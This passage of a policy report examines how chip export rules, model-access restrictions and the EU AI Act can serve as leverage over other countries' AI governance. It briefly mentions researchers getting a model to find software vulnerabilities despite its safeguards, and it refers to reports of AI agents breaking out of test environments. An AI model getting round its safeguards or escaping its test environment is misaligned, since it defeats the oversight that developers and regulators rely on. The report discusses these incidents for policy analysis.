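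The rule also adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A digital link is enough. This makes it harder to split a large rental into small ones, as some bank customers split a large cash deposit to stay below the reporting threshold. But a Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators and use them for separate jobs, and no single operator would see the total.

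One notable exception covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those behind online shops and video feeds. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) suggests that it may benefit some social media and e-commerce companies. The exception will be hard to police because the same chips can rank videos one week and train a chatbot the next, and an operator that knows only how many chips a customer is renting can't tell which they are being used for.

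### Knowing the customer's customer

A chip seller must now find out whom its customers serve. To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, it must obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers and be able to give that information to BIS. Those checks must cover direct and indirect ownership and control.

This goes beyond what the FATF normally expects of a correspondent bank. Under its 2016 guidance, a correspondent must check the foreign bank and the quality of its controls, but not each of that bank's customers. A closer match is the case in which those customers can draw on the correspondent account themselves. The correspondent must then make sure that the foreign bank has checked them and can supply the results on request. A company that rents chips in Johor is like those customers because it uses the American hardware directly.

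If a data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the chip seller knows about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Similarly, under US banking law, if a foreign bank ignores an American subpoena for records, officials can order its correspondent to close the account within ten business days. The chip rule takes effect sooner because it requires neither a subpoena nor suspicion of a particular customer.

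The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips to serve local businesses and later offers them to Chinese companies above the threshold, US law treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. The obligation falls on whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in importing them, and it also covers data centres abroad run by American companies. Sellers must tell buyers about it in advance, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026). The US government therefore has a legal claim over chips that have already been exported, but still has no physical means of stopping their use.

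Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", in the rule's words. This penalty is weaker than losing a dollar account, because it would have little effect on an operator that expects to buy no more American chips.

Most operators expect to buy more chips. In a hypothetical example, a Malaysian company rents out 10,000 chips at $2 an hour, including 800 H100s to a Chinese customer. The Chinese contract brings in about $14 million a year and the whole business about $175 million. If keeping the Chinese customer puts the next order of 10,000 chips at risk, the operator will probably drop it without waiting for a licence. It may also turn away smaller Chinese customers that are well within the limit, since checking them takes effort and a mistake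 could be expensive. An operator that built its data centre mainly for Chinese customers can't drop them so easily and has a strong incentive to hide who they are.

This would be the kind of private enforcement that makes the FATF's lists effective, and the rule creates better conditions for it than the chip controls alone did. It is too soon to know whether it will happen, because the first deadline has not passed and BIS has said only that it will review applications case by case.

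The remote-access rule uses a similar method to Egan and Heim's scheme, but for a different purpose. They wanted to help the government notice dangerous AI development, whoever was doing it. The rule applies based on where a customer's owners are located. It would restrict a Chinese company that tested its models carefully as much as one that did no testing, but it would not restrict a reckless French company. The same customer checks could support a safety rule, but someone would have to decide which customers or countries failed it.

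### Five countries on a list

A separate part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The US government sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, so advanced chips shipped to or within these countries now generally need a licence, whatever their use. About 40 countries already faced such a requirement.

BIS will decide applications case by case. According to the second National Law Review article, BIS will consider national security, the effectiveness of the country's own export controls and how well its officials cooperate with BIS on enforcement. This resembles the FATF's grey list in that a foreign government's performance affects what its companies can obtain. BIS can also add countries, so others have a reason to improve their controls before it names them.

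The rule reportedly also contains a more direct threat. According to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026), Washington will monitor countries that tolerate violations or allow evasion of the controls, and could restrict their exports to the United States, limit their access to other kinds of semiconductors or lower their classification in the export-control system. The Vanguard USA (2026) also reports the monitoring and the import restrictions. Import restrictions could do great harm even to a country with no interest in advanced AI chips, but that pressure would come from the American consumer market rather than from compute.

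The procedure, however, differs from the FATF's, which involves a joint assessment and an agreed action plan. Here, one government assesses countries against its own security interests, and neither The Legal 500 nor the second National Law Review article describes a procedure for leaving the list. The United Arab Emirates obtained favourable terms in July 2026, including a presumption that BIS will approve most licences, and The Legal 500 notes that the new rule preserves them. Other governments may conclude that a bilateral deal with Washington works better than stricter controls.

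The listing also lets companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States receive chips in the five countries without a licence, provided that the supplier sends BIS monthly reports naming the parties, products and quantities. Amazon can therefore expand in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian competitor can. If customers move to American clouds as a result, more of the five countries' computing will come under direct US jurisdiction. The exemption may increase American leverage more than the licences do, but it also gives local companies a grievance.

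### Responses in Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil

Malaysia has the most at stake. Data centres and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply with US rules on AI chips and that the government would inform all 117 approved projects once the requirements were clear, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He also said that Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips in breach of the rules.

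A week later Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia also promised to tell data centres not to serve companies that Washington had blacklisted.

Malaysia's government plans a law that would make data centres disclose how much electricity they use and how many controlled GPUs they import. Johari announced the plan on 12 November, a few days before the US rule came out, so the rule can't have caused it, though American pressure over smuggling may have. Malaysia had agreed to help enforce the rule, but Johari's ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers and so did not know whom the rule would affect.

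CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the restrictions could take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 in the worst case, which assumed six months of disruption and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. That is about a seventh of the 1.4% of national income that the average country would lose in the financial cut-off described earlier. The two estimates use different methods, and CIMB did not model a complete loss of access, but for now the threat to Malaysia seems much smaller than that of losing the dollar.

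Malaysia's compliance has limits. On 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. It would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar was talking about factories more than data centres, but his position was that Malaysia would let Washington set terms for American companies without imposing those terms on everyone else.

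Singapore offered more practical help. CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* reports that its ministries said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and looking for ways to give Singaporean companies "trusted access". Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the government knew exactly how local data centres used their chips and could arrange for American officials to check. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* adds that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1% of the chips, since most went straight to other countries. Wong could therefore expect to cope with losing some of the trade passing through Singapore, and he was more worried about supplies for local users.

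On 17 November Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, spoke to the US official in charge of export controls. They agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*. Singapore maintains that it does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it acts against companies that use Singapore to get around them, which may amount to nearly the same thing in practice.

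Brazil set up a task force to measure the effects, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). ABES, an association of about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, complained that exempting American subsidiaries could make competition unequal. Queiroz's *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (2026) points out that the licences could also affect the government's plans to buy a supercomputer and to attract data centres through the Redata programme.

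The early responses from Malaysia and Singapore fit Drezner's expectation that coercion works best on friendly countries. Both had good relations with Washington to protect, and neither had to give up much to cooperate. Washington has so far asked them to help enforce its export controls, so their cooperation doesn't test whether it could persuade them to regulate their own AI developers.

### Gaps in the rule

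The rule's legal basis is uncertain. For years BIS had advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mondaq's *House passes Remote Access Security Act* lists Senate sponsors from both parties, but the bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless the Senate acts first.

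BIS now argues that some of these services were illegal all along, because the October 2023 controls already covered data centres where a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of the computing power. It says companies that broke this rule should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and the first National Law Review article mocks them at length.

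A court might eventually agree with the critics, but the 2018 law behind the controls shields them from most of the usual legal challenges to a regulation, and a chip buyer has a strong reason not to sue the government that approves its purchases. Many companies will probably obey a legally doubtful rule, much as European banks obeyed American sanctions that their own governments disputed.

The rule also leaves a gap for data centres inside the United States. It restricts exports and transfers abroad, so a Chinese company can still rent processors in Virginia, as the first National Law Review article explains. The Treasury's financial controls, by contrast, cover payments that pass through New York. Renting in the United States does expose the Chinese customer to a later American order, and the Remote Access Security Act would probably allow BIS to close the gap.

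The rule also depends on data centres using American technology. A data centre abroad that used only Chinese-made processors would be much less exposed. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break US export law, but it has little leverage over an operator that buys nothing American. Huawei can't yet supply enough chips for this to be common.

Enforcement may be the more immediate problem. The Center for a New American Security reported in 2025 that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a single export-control officer covering Southeast Asia and Australia. Even with more staff, BIS would have to rely on what data centres report about their customers, and operators can report only what they know. Banks also rely on information from foreign banks, but national supervisors inspect those banks, and the Financial Action Task Force assesses the supervisors.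 Data centres have no comparable system of inspection.

### Computing at home

Governments had begun paying for domestic AI data centres before the 2025 cut-offs. The cases of Nayara and the International Criminal Court gave them another argument for "sovereign compute", the officials' term for computing capacity under a country's own control. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German public body.

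Microsoft had tried to calm European customers that April by promising to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The promise to litigate has some value, but it doesn't guarantee that Microsoft would win, or that it would defy an order if it lost.

The European Union aims to raise €20 billion for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. India subsidises domestic access to tens of thousands of GPUs. These projects are large for public research but much smaller than Colossus 2. They could keep hospitals, ministries and universities running if an American cloud company withdrew, though they would not replace everything businesses rent from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

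Most of these projects also run on American chips. Europe's most powerful supercomputer, JUPITER in western Germany, contains about 24,000 Nvidia processors. JUPITER doesn't use a rented cloud, so no American cloud company can cut it off. But the remote-access rule applies to its chips as it does to those in Johor, and its owners will need a supplier when the processors wear out or become outdated. A country that moves its computing from a rented cloud to a machine like this no longer risks losing it overnight, but may eventually be unable to replace the machine.

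## Can developers withhold their most capable models?

A country with its own data centre still needs a model to run. The developers of the leading American models do not release the weights, so a customer whose account they close has no copy to keep running.

### What the provider can see and switch off

A customer opening an account gives the provider a name and a means of payment. The provider can see roughly where the customer is connecting from and can ask a business customer who its owners are. Once the customer starts using the model, the provider sees more than a bank or a chip-rental company would.

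| | Correspondent bank | Company renting out chips | Developer selling access through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | Payer, recipient and amount | Number of chips and hours of use | Every request and every answer |
| What it can withdraw | Future payments | Use of the chips | Use of the model, or of one of its abilities |
| What the customer keeps | Money already received | Models and data already downloaded | Answers already received |

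A provider can withdraw a single ability while still selling the model, as the AI developer Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests, block those that look like preparation for a cyberattack and pass them to an older model, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around these safeguards, a policy it admits "carries real costs for us with customers" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

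A model provider knows less about who is using its models when its customer is a software company with its own users, just as a correspondent bank has trouble seeing its customers' customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who ran several projects on OpenAI's models. OpenAI warned the developer about traffic from unsupported countries, but the developer couldn't tell which project it came from.

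### Bans by location and by owner

In June 2024 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, told users that from 9 July it would block API traffic from places where it did not offer its services. It named no countries, but its list of supported countries omitted China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Alibaba and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, promptly invited affected customers to switch to their models, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its cloud, said it would keep serving eligible customers in China. A software company in Shanghai could therefore replace OpenAI with a local rival or, in some cases, buy the same model from Microsoft.

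Anthropic went further in September 2025. Its terms already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions. The US Treasury uses almost the same ownership test in its sanctions. Anthropic said that China could compel such companies to share data or help its intelligence services.

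No law required Anthropic to do this. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive told the Financial Times the decision would cost the company revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic had just reported revenue running at more than $5 billion a year, so it was giving up a few per cent of its sales, a significant loss but one that such a fast-growing company could afford.

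Both bans were meant to deny China access. Neither company told China what it could do to regain access, so the bans don't show whether threatening to cut off access could change a government's policy. They did give Alibaba and Zhipu a more protected home market, the side effect that Clayton and colleagues expect from an export ban.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, can defeat a ban on a model in a way that has no equivalent for dollar payments. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor with access to a model's answers can do the same, and closing its account doesn't remove what its own model has already learned.

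Anthropic mentioned distillation when it announced the 2025 ban but gave no figures. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month.

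Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's figures, because they come from its own logs and depend on its judgement about who was behind each account. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it campaigns for stricter controls on chip exports to China.

Even if the numbers are right, their importance varies widely among the three companies. DeepSeek reported using about 1.5 million examples to refine its V3 model after the main stage of training. The exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would equal a tenth of that number, and those attributed to MiniMax nearly nine times it. Distillation could have helped MiniMax a lot and DeepSeek little, though a count of exchanges doesn't show how useful they were or whether the companies trained a model on them.

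The accusation also implies that Anthropic's checks failed thousands of times, since it did not knowingly sell to any of these companies. A developer can reduce the risk of copying by giving access only to a few vetted customers. But then few people come to depend on the model, and threatening to withdraw it has less effect.

### Asking for Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the initial release of Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, which helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to break in. By June, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

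Foreign governments and banks soon wanted to join, and Japan sought access through the US government, although the model was a private company's product. On 12 May executives of Japan's three largest banks met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in Tokyo, and the American side said it would consider their request favourably. *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reports that the Japanese government had also asked Washington to let the banks in. Bessent then promised Japan's government and financial institutions access within two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI*.

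In early June, Japan's government and some of its banks gained access to Claude Mythos. They were among about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries that Anthropic was adding. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of the countries, including France, Germany, India and South Korea, and describes them all as friendly to the United States.

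The European Union had a harder time getting access. Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May, but the two sides still had to agree on terms. They had not settled how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while ENISA used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. By 10 September, ENISA was testing a later version, Mythos 5, but did not get the newest, Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

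Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had evaluated the original Mythos before its release. But it did not get Mythos 5.1 either, according to an unnamed source in the same Business Standard report. If that is right, even a government that had invested heavily in testing AI and had cooperated with Anthropic from the start could not count on access to the next version.

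OpenAI also restricted its most capable model. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. ENISA was among those testing Astra that month, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The published conditions for all this access concern security. Each Glasswing partner must meet Anthropic's security requirements, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned against using the model for undemocratic purposes. Reports of the Japanese and European negotiations mention no demand that a government adopt or enforce an AI law. Rich governments plainly wanted the model, but Anthropic apparently asked them only to handle it safely.

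### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US government showed in June that it could close an American developer's API almost immediately. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

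On 12 June Anthropic received a letter citing national security. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The letter barred every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

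This was faster than anything an exporter could do to a delivered chip. But it was very crude, because a provider that can inspect every request may still not know the user's nationality. Software that calls the model automatically makes the problem worse. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advised companies to look for foreign employees who might be reaching the models indirectly through such software.

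Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, the order kept foreigners from using an ability that a Chinese company already offered. But Anthropic ran the test itself and covered only what was in the Amazon report, so the result doesn't rule out other weaknesses in the model.

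The US government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company had also promised the government early access to important new models for testing, quick warnings about serious failures of its safeguards, and staff and compute for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to work on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

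Here, withdrawing access to a model did affect how a developer manages the risks of AI. Earlier cooperation partly explains this, since Anthropic had already been working with the government on testing for nearly two years. The effect also spread to OpenAI, which at the government's request first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved. But Washington was pressuring American companies that it could have regulated in other ways, and it did so by threatening their sales.

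For foreign governments, the episode was mainly a warning. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, asked the United States to explain the suspension, according to ABC Color's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026). Users in Tokyo had lost Fable 5 because of a report by Amazon's researchers, and Japan could not have restored access by changing its laws, whereas a grey-listed country has an action plan to follow. Japan's experience illustrated a risk Chatham House had raised in April, when it cited Washington's unpredictability and cautioned middle powers against entrusting their security to AI systems they did not control.

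### A rule that never took effect

The June letter applied to one company. In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration had issued a general control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. A companion foreign direct product rule extended the control to certain models trained abroad on American technology.

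Neither measure was ever enforced. In May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the regulation. Industry and American allies had both protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster. The National Law Review reports that the Commerce Department formally removed the control on weights and the companion measure in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips.

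The control would have applied to copies of the weights, for example when a developer moved a model to a data centre abroad. Selling answers through an API doesn't give the customer a copy, so the control would not have restricted who could open an account. The June letter relied on a much broader reading of export law, and Ghaffary and Eastland report that it raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to a model. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left those questions unanswered.

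Unless the US government sends another letter, developers decide whom to serve. This resembles private enforcement by banks, except that banks with dollar business all fear the same fines, while an AI developer that turns away a customer over a safety concern may lose the business to a competitor. Chatham House recommends that the United States and its partners jointly control who can query the most capable models, what they can ask and on what scale. That would give developers a common rule, but it would require more trust in the US government than the June order encouraged.

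### What a government would lose

Access to the best model may be worth a lot, but usually not for long. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In one respect, this prediction was too cautious. Major Japanese banks had obtained OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber by about the end of May, less than two months after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, and Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security* describes the two models as having similar cyber capabilities. Anthropic alone could therefore have gained little leverage over those banks by threatening to withhold Mythos.

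If all the American developers withheld their best models from a country together, its loss would last until someone else caught up. Suppose access is worth $10 million a month more to the country than the best alternative, and the alternative catches up after nine months. Losing access would then cost the country $90 million in total. If keeping access meant accepting an AI rule that cost the country $2 million a month, the rule's total cost would reach $90 million after 45 months, so a government that expected the rule to be permanent should refuse it.

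If the American developers instead stay nine months ahead, they always have a newer model to withhold, and the country loses $10 million every month it is excluded. It should then be willing to accept the $2 million rule. The developers' leverage therefore depends on keeping their lead and on how far behind they leave the best open-weight models, which nobody can withhold.

In ordinary commercial use, the lead seems to be worth fairly little. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers could still use competitors' models or Claude Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic had sold to the public until that week. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had to switch their software to another model and check that it worked. This is a nuisance, and it can be slow in a bank or hospital. But a firm that translates contracts or answers customers' emails can manage with an older model,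 so its country's finance minister is unlikely to hear about the disruption.

Cyber defence is different, because a few months can decide whether a system's owner or an attacker finds a flaw first. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on the software of a typical Glasswing partner could affect more than 100 million people. In May, Japan's financial regulator urged banks to prepare for the risk with measures that included suspending their systems. Katayama said it was "unacceptable" for the country's financial institutions to fall behind those abroad. Large banks and a finance minister were both alarmed about losing access, which is close to the lobbying that a FATF listing provokes.

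Even here, a country refused access to Mythos would lose less than it might fear. Much of the software it depends on comes from companies such as Microsoft and Apple, which had early access to Mythos and send fixes to customers everywhere. The country would mostly be exposed through software written for its own use, such as a tax authority's database or a bank's old accounting system. Anthropic also says that organisations can now find flaws faster than they can verify and repair them. A ministry with too few engineers would therefore gain little from a longer list of flaws. CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* noted in June that some experts' early fears about Mythos as a tool for attackers "now seem overstated".

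Withholding a defensive tool could also endanger the country that withheld it. American banks exchange payments and data with Japanese banks every day, and a criminal group that broke into a bank in Tokyo could use that access to reach others. The United States can cut a foreign bank off from dollars without making its own banks easier to rob, but leaving that bank's software unrepaired might put them at risk.

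## Can large consumer markets set the conditions of entry?

Suppliers of chips, rented computing and frontier models have power over their buyers, but a government with many rich consumers also has power over suppliers. It can admit only products that meet its rules, so companies must comply or sell elsewhere. The European Union (EU), with about 450 million people, has long done this with toys and chemicals and now does so with AI.

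Conditions of entry can apply to firms or to states. If they apply to firms, a developer in Seoul may sell in Europe once its own model meets European rules, regardless of South Korean law. If they apply to states, the developer cannot sell there until South Korea adopts and enforces adequate rules. Conditions on states are closer to the FATF's method, because they give even a firm whose own models comply a reason to press its government. The EU's AI law sets conditions on firms. Nobody has yet imposed AI conditions on states, but researchers have worked out in some detail how to do it.

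### What Brussels can demand of a developer

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies to anyone who puts an AI system or model on the European market, wherever they are based. Its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding tools, took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers have to write technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

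The Act sets stricter rules for models that pose "systemic risks", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses them. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) lists the risks, which include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. Developers of these models must test for such risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

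For the first year the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not penalise anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to take a case through several steps:

1. It sends the developer a formal request for information, with a deadline and a warning of fines for false or incomplete answers.
2. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.
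3. It can order the developer to correct a problem or fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).
4. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

Withdrawal from the market is the most serious threat. A developer with $50 billion in annual sales, 15% of them in the EU, and a 20% profit margin could be fined at most $1.5 billion. Losing the European market would cost it about $1.5 billion in profit every year ($50 billion × 0.15 × 0.2), and its customers would get used to a rival's model. By the inequality C ≤ V − V₀, the developer should accept European rules that cost it up to $1.5 billion a year.

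The AI Office first used its new powers in late August. According to Mondaq, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and outside evaluation. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. Arab 48 reports instead that the 30-odd companies, some of them Chinese, were asked about safety and security. etailment links the requests to incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. By mid-October the Commission was reviewing the replies and had not named the companies. A request for information doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

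Since 2 December, the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the same day, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. If app stores start removing doubtful apps to avoid trouble with Brussels, they will act much like banks that drop risky customers. They could also reach small foreign developers that would ignore a letter from the Commission.

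The part of the Act most like a customs check requires companies to show that a "high-risk" system, such as software for hiring staff, conforms to the rules before they sell it. The EU has postponed this part until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products it already regulates, such as medical devices.

The AI Office has hired another 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises it, and the Commission is building secure facilities to test models itself. The staff is small for a worldwide industry, but only a few dozen companies make models advanced enough to need close attention.

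### The Brussels effect

European officials hoped that the Act would change AI well beyond Europe. In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies apply European rules worldwide even where no government requires them to. In her 2020 book of the same name, she gives five conditions for this effect. The market must be large, the regulator must be competent, and the rules must be stricter than other countries'. Consumers must be unable to escape the rules by moving, and companies must find it impractical to make a separate version for Europe.

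Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted these conditions to AI. They added that the industry should consist of a few multinational companies, because a company that sells in only one country can't carry its rules to another. They also turned Bradford's last condition into a comparison of costs. In simplified form, a company that already has a European version will sell it in the rest of the world if

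R₁ − K₁ ≥ R₂ − K₂ − F − D

Here R₁ is what the European version would earn outside the EU, and K₁ is the cost of complying with European rules for those extra sales. R₂ and K₂ are the same quantities for a separate version made for the rest of the world. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with that version, and D is the cost of maintaining two products.

Suppose a company's European version would earn $96 million abroad and cost $1 million in compliance, leaving $95 million. A separate version for customers abroad would earn $100 million because they prefer it, but would cost $1 million in fixed compliance and $8 million to maintain, leaving $91 million. The company would therefore sell the European version everywhere. If maintaining two versions cost only $1 million, the separate version would leave $98 million, and the company would follow the European rules only in Europe.

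Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world market for AI. They expected some of the Act's requirements to spread, especially those that would force a developer to change a product early in its design. They thought requirements that a company could meet with a label or a notice at the start of a chat were less likely to spread. They also warned that companies might launch products elsewhere before bringing them to Europe.

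Several well-known products have followed that last pattern.

| Product | First wide release | Release in the EU | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | May 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, at first without image features | Privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Competition law |
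| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excludes developers based in the EU | Meta cited unpredictable regulation |

These companies released their products elsewhere before they were ready for Europe. Delaying only the European release was easy because software can check where a user is. But most of the products did eventually reach Europe, so the companies evidently thought the European market was worth some extra work. Privacy and competition law caused most of the delays, before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The delays are therefore only indirect evidence of how developers will respond to the Act.

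Italy is a better example of a government using market access to get specific changes. On 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT after the country's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing their data. The regulator then published a list of demands, including age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI made enough of the changes to return on 28 April. That week it also gave users everywhere an option to keep their chats out of training, though it did not say Italy was the reason. The published demands and quick return are much like the FATF's action plans, except that a company had to act instead of a government.

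The AI Act's rules for the most advanced models may spread further than its rules for apps, because many of them apply to the model itself. If a developer tests a model for its ability to help make biological weapons before releasing it in Europe, it has also tested the model it sells in Japan. Training a separate model for Europe would cost far more than using a location check to change an app for European users. But a developer could still release the model in Japan before running the European tests, in which case the rules would not protect the model's first users.

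OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the Act, according to Arab 48. It is hard to tell how much the Act has changed their behaviour, because OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models for dangerous abilities before the Act required this.

If the Commission carried out its most serious threat and withdrew a leading model from the EU market, European companies would lose a tool that their American competitors still had, while the developer would keep most of its world market. The EU negotiated for months over access to Mythos, which shows how much its officials want such models. Developers know this, so they may doubt that the Commission would exclude them over anything less than a serious danger.

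### From companies to governments

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers may move to countries with weaker rules. A developer that moves but keeps its European customers must still follow the AI Act, which applies wherever the developer trained its model. The article proposes that developers keep "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained and tested a model, as a condition of market access. But this would still be a condition on firms, and it would give the government of a developer's new home country no added reason to regulate.

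A government might copy the AI Act because it likes the law or because its own companies already comply with it. Siegmann and Anderljung thought governments were likely to copy parts of the Act for such reasons, but they considered trade pressure an implausible reason because the Act offers little to countries that pass equivalent laws.

Under European privacy law, the Commission can declare that another country protects personal data adequately, which lets companies send Europeans' data there without special safeguards. Japan adopted extra rules for European data before it obtained this status in January 2019. The AI Act offers no similar reward to a country that regulates AI well.

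### Certifying countries

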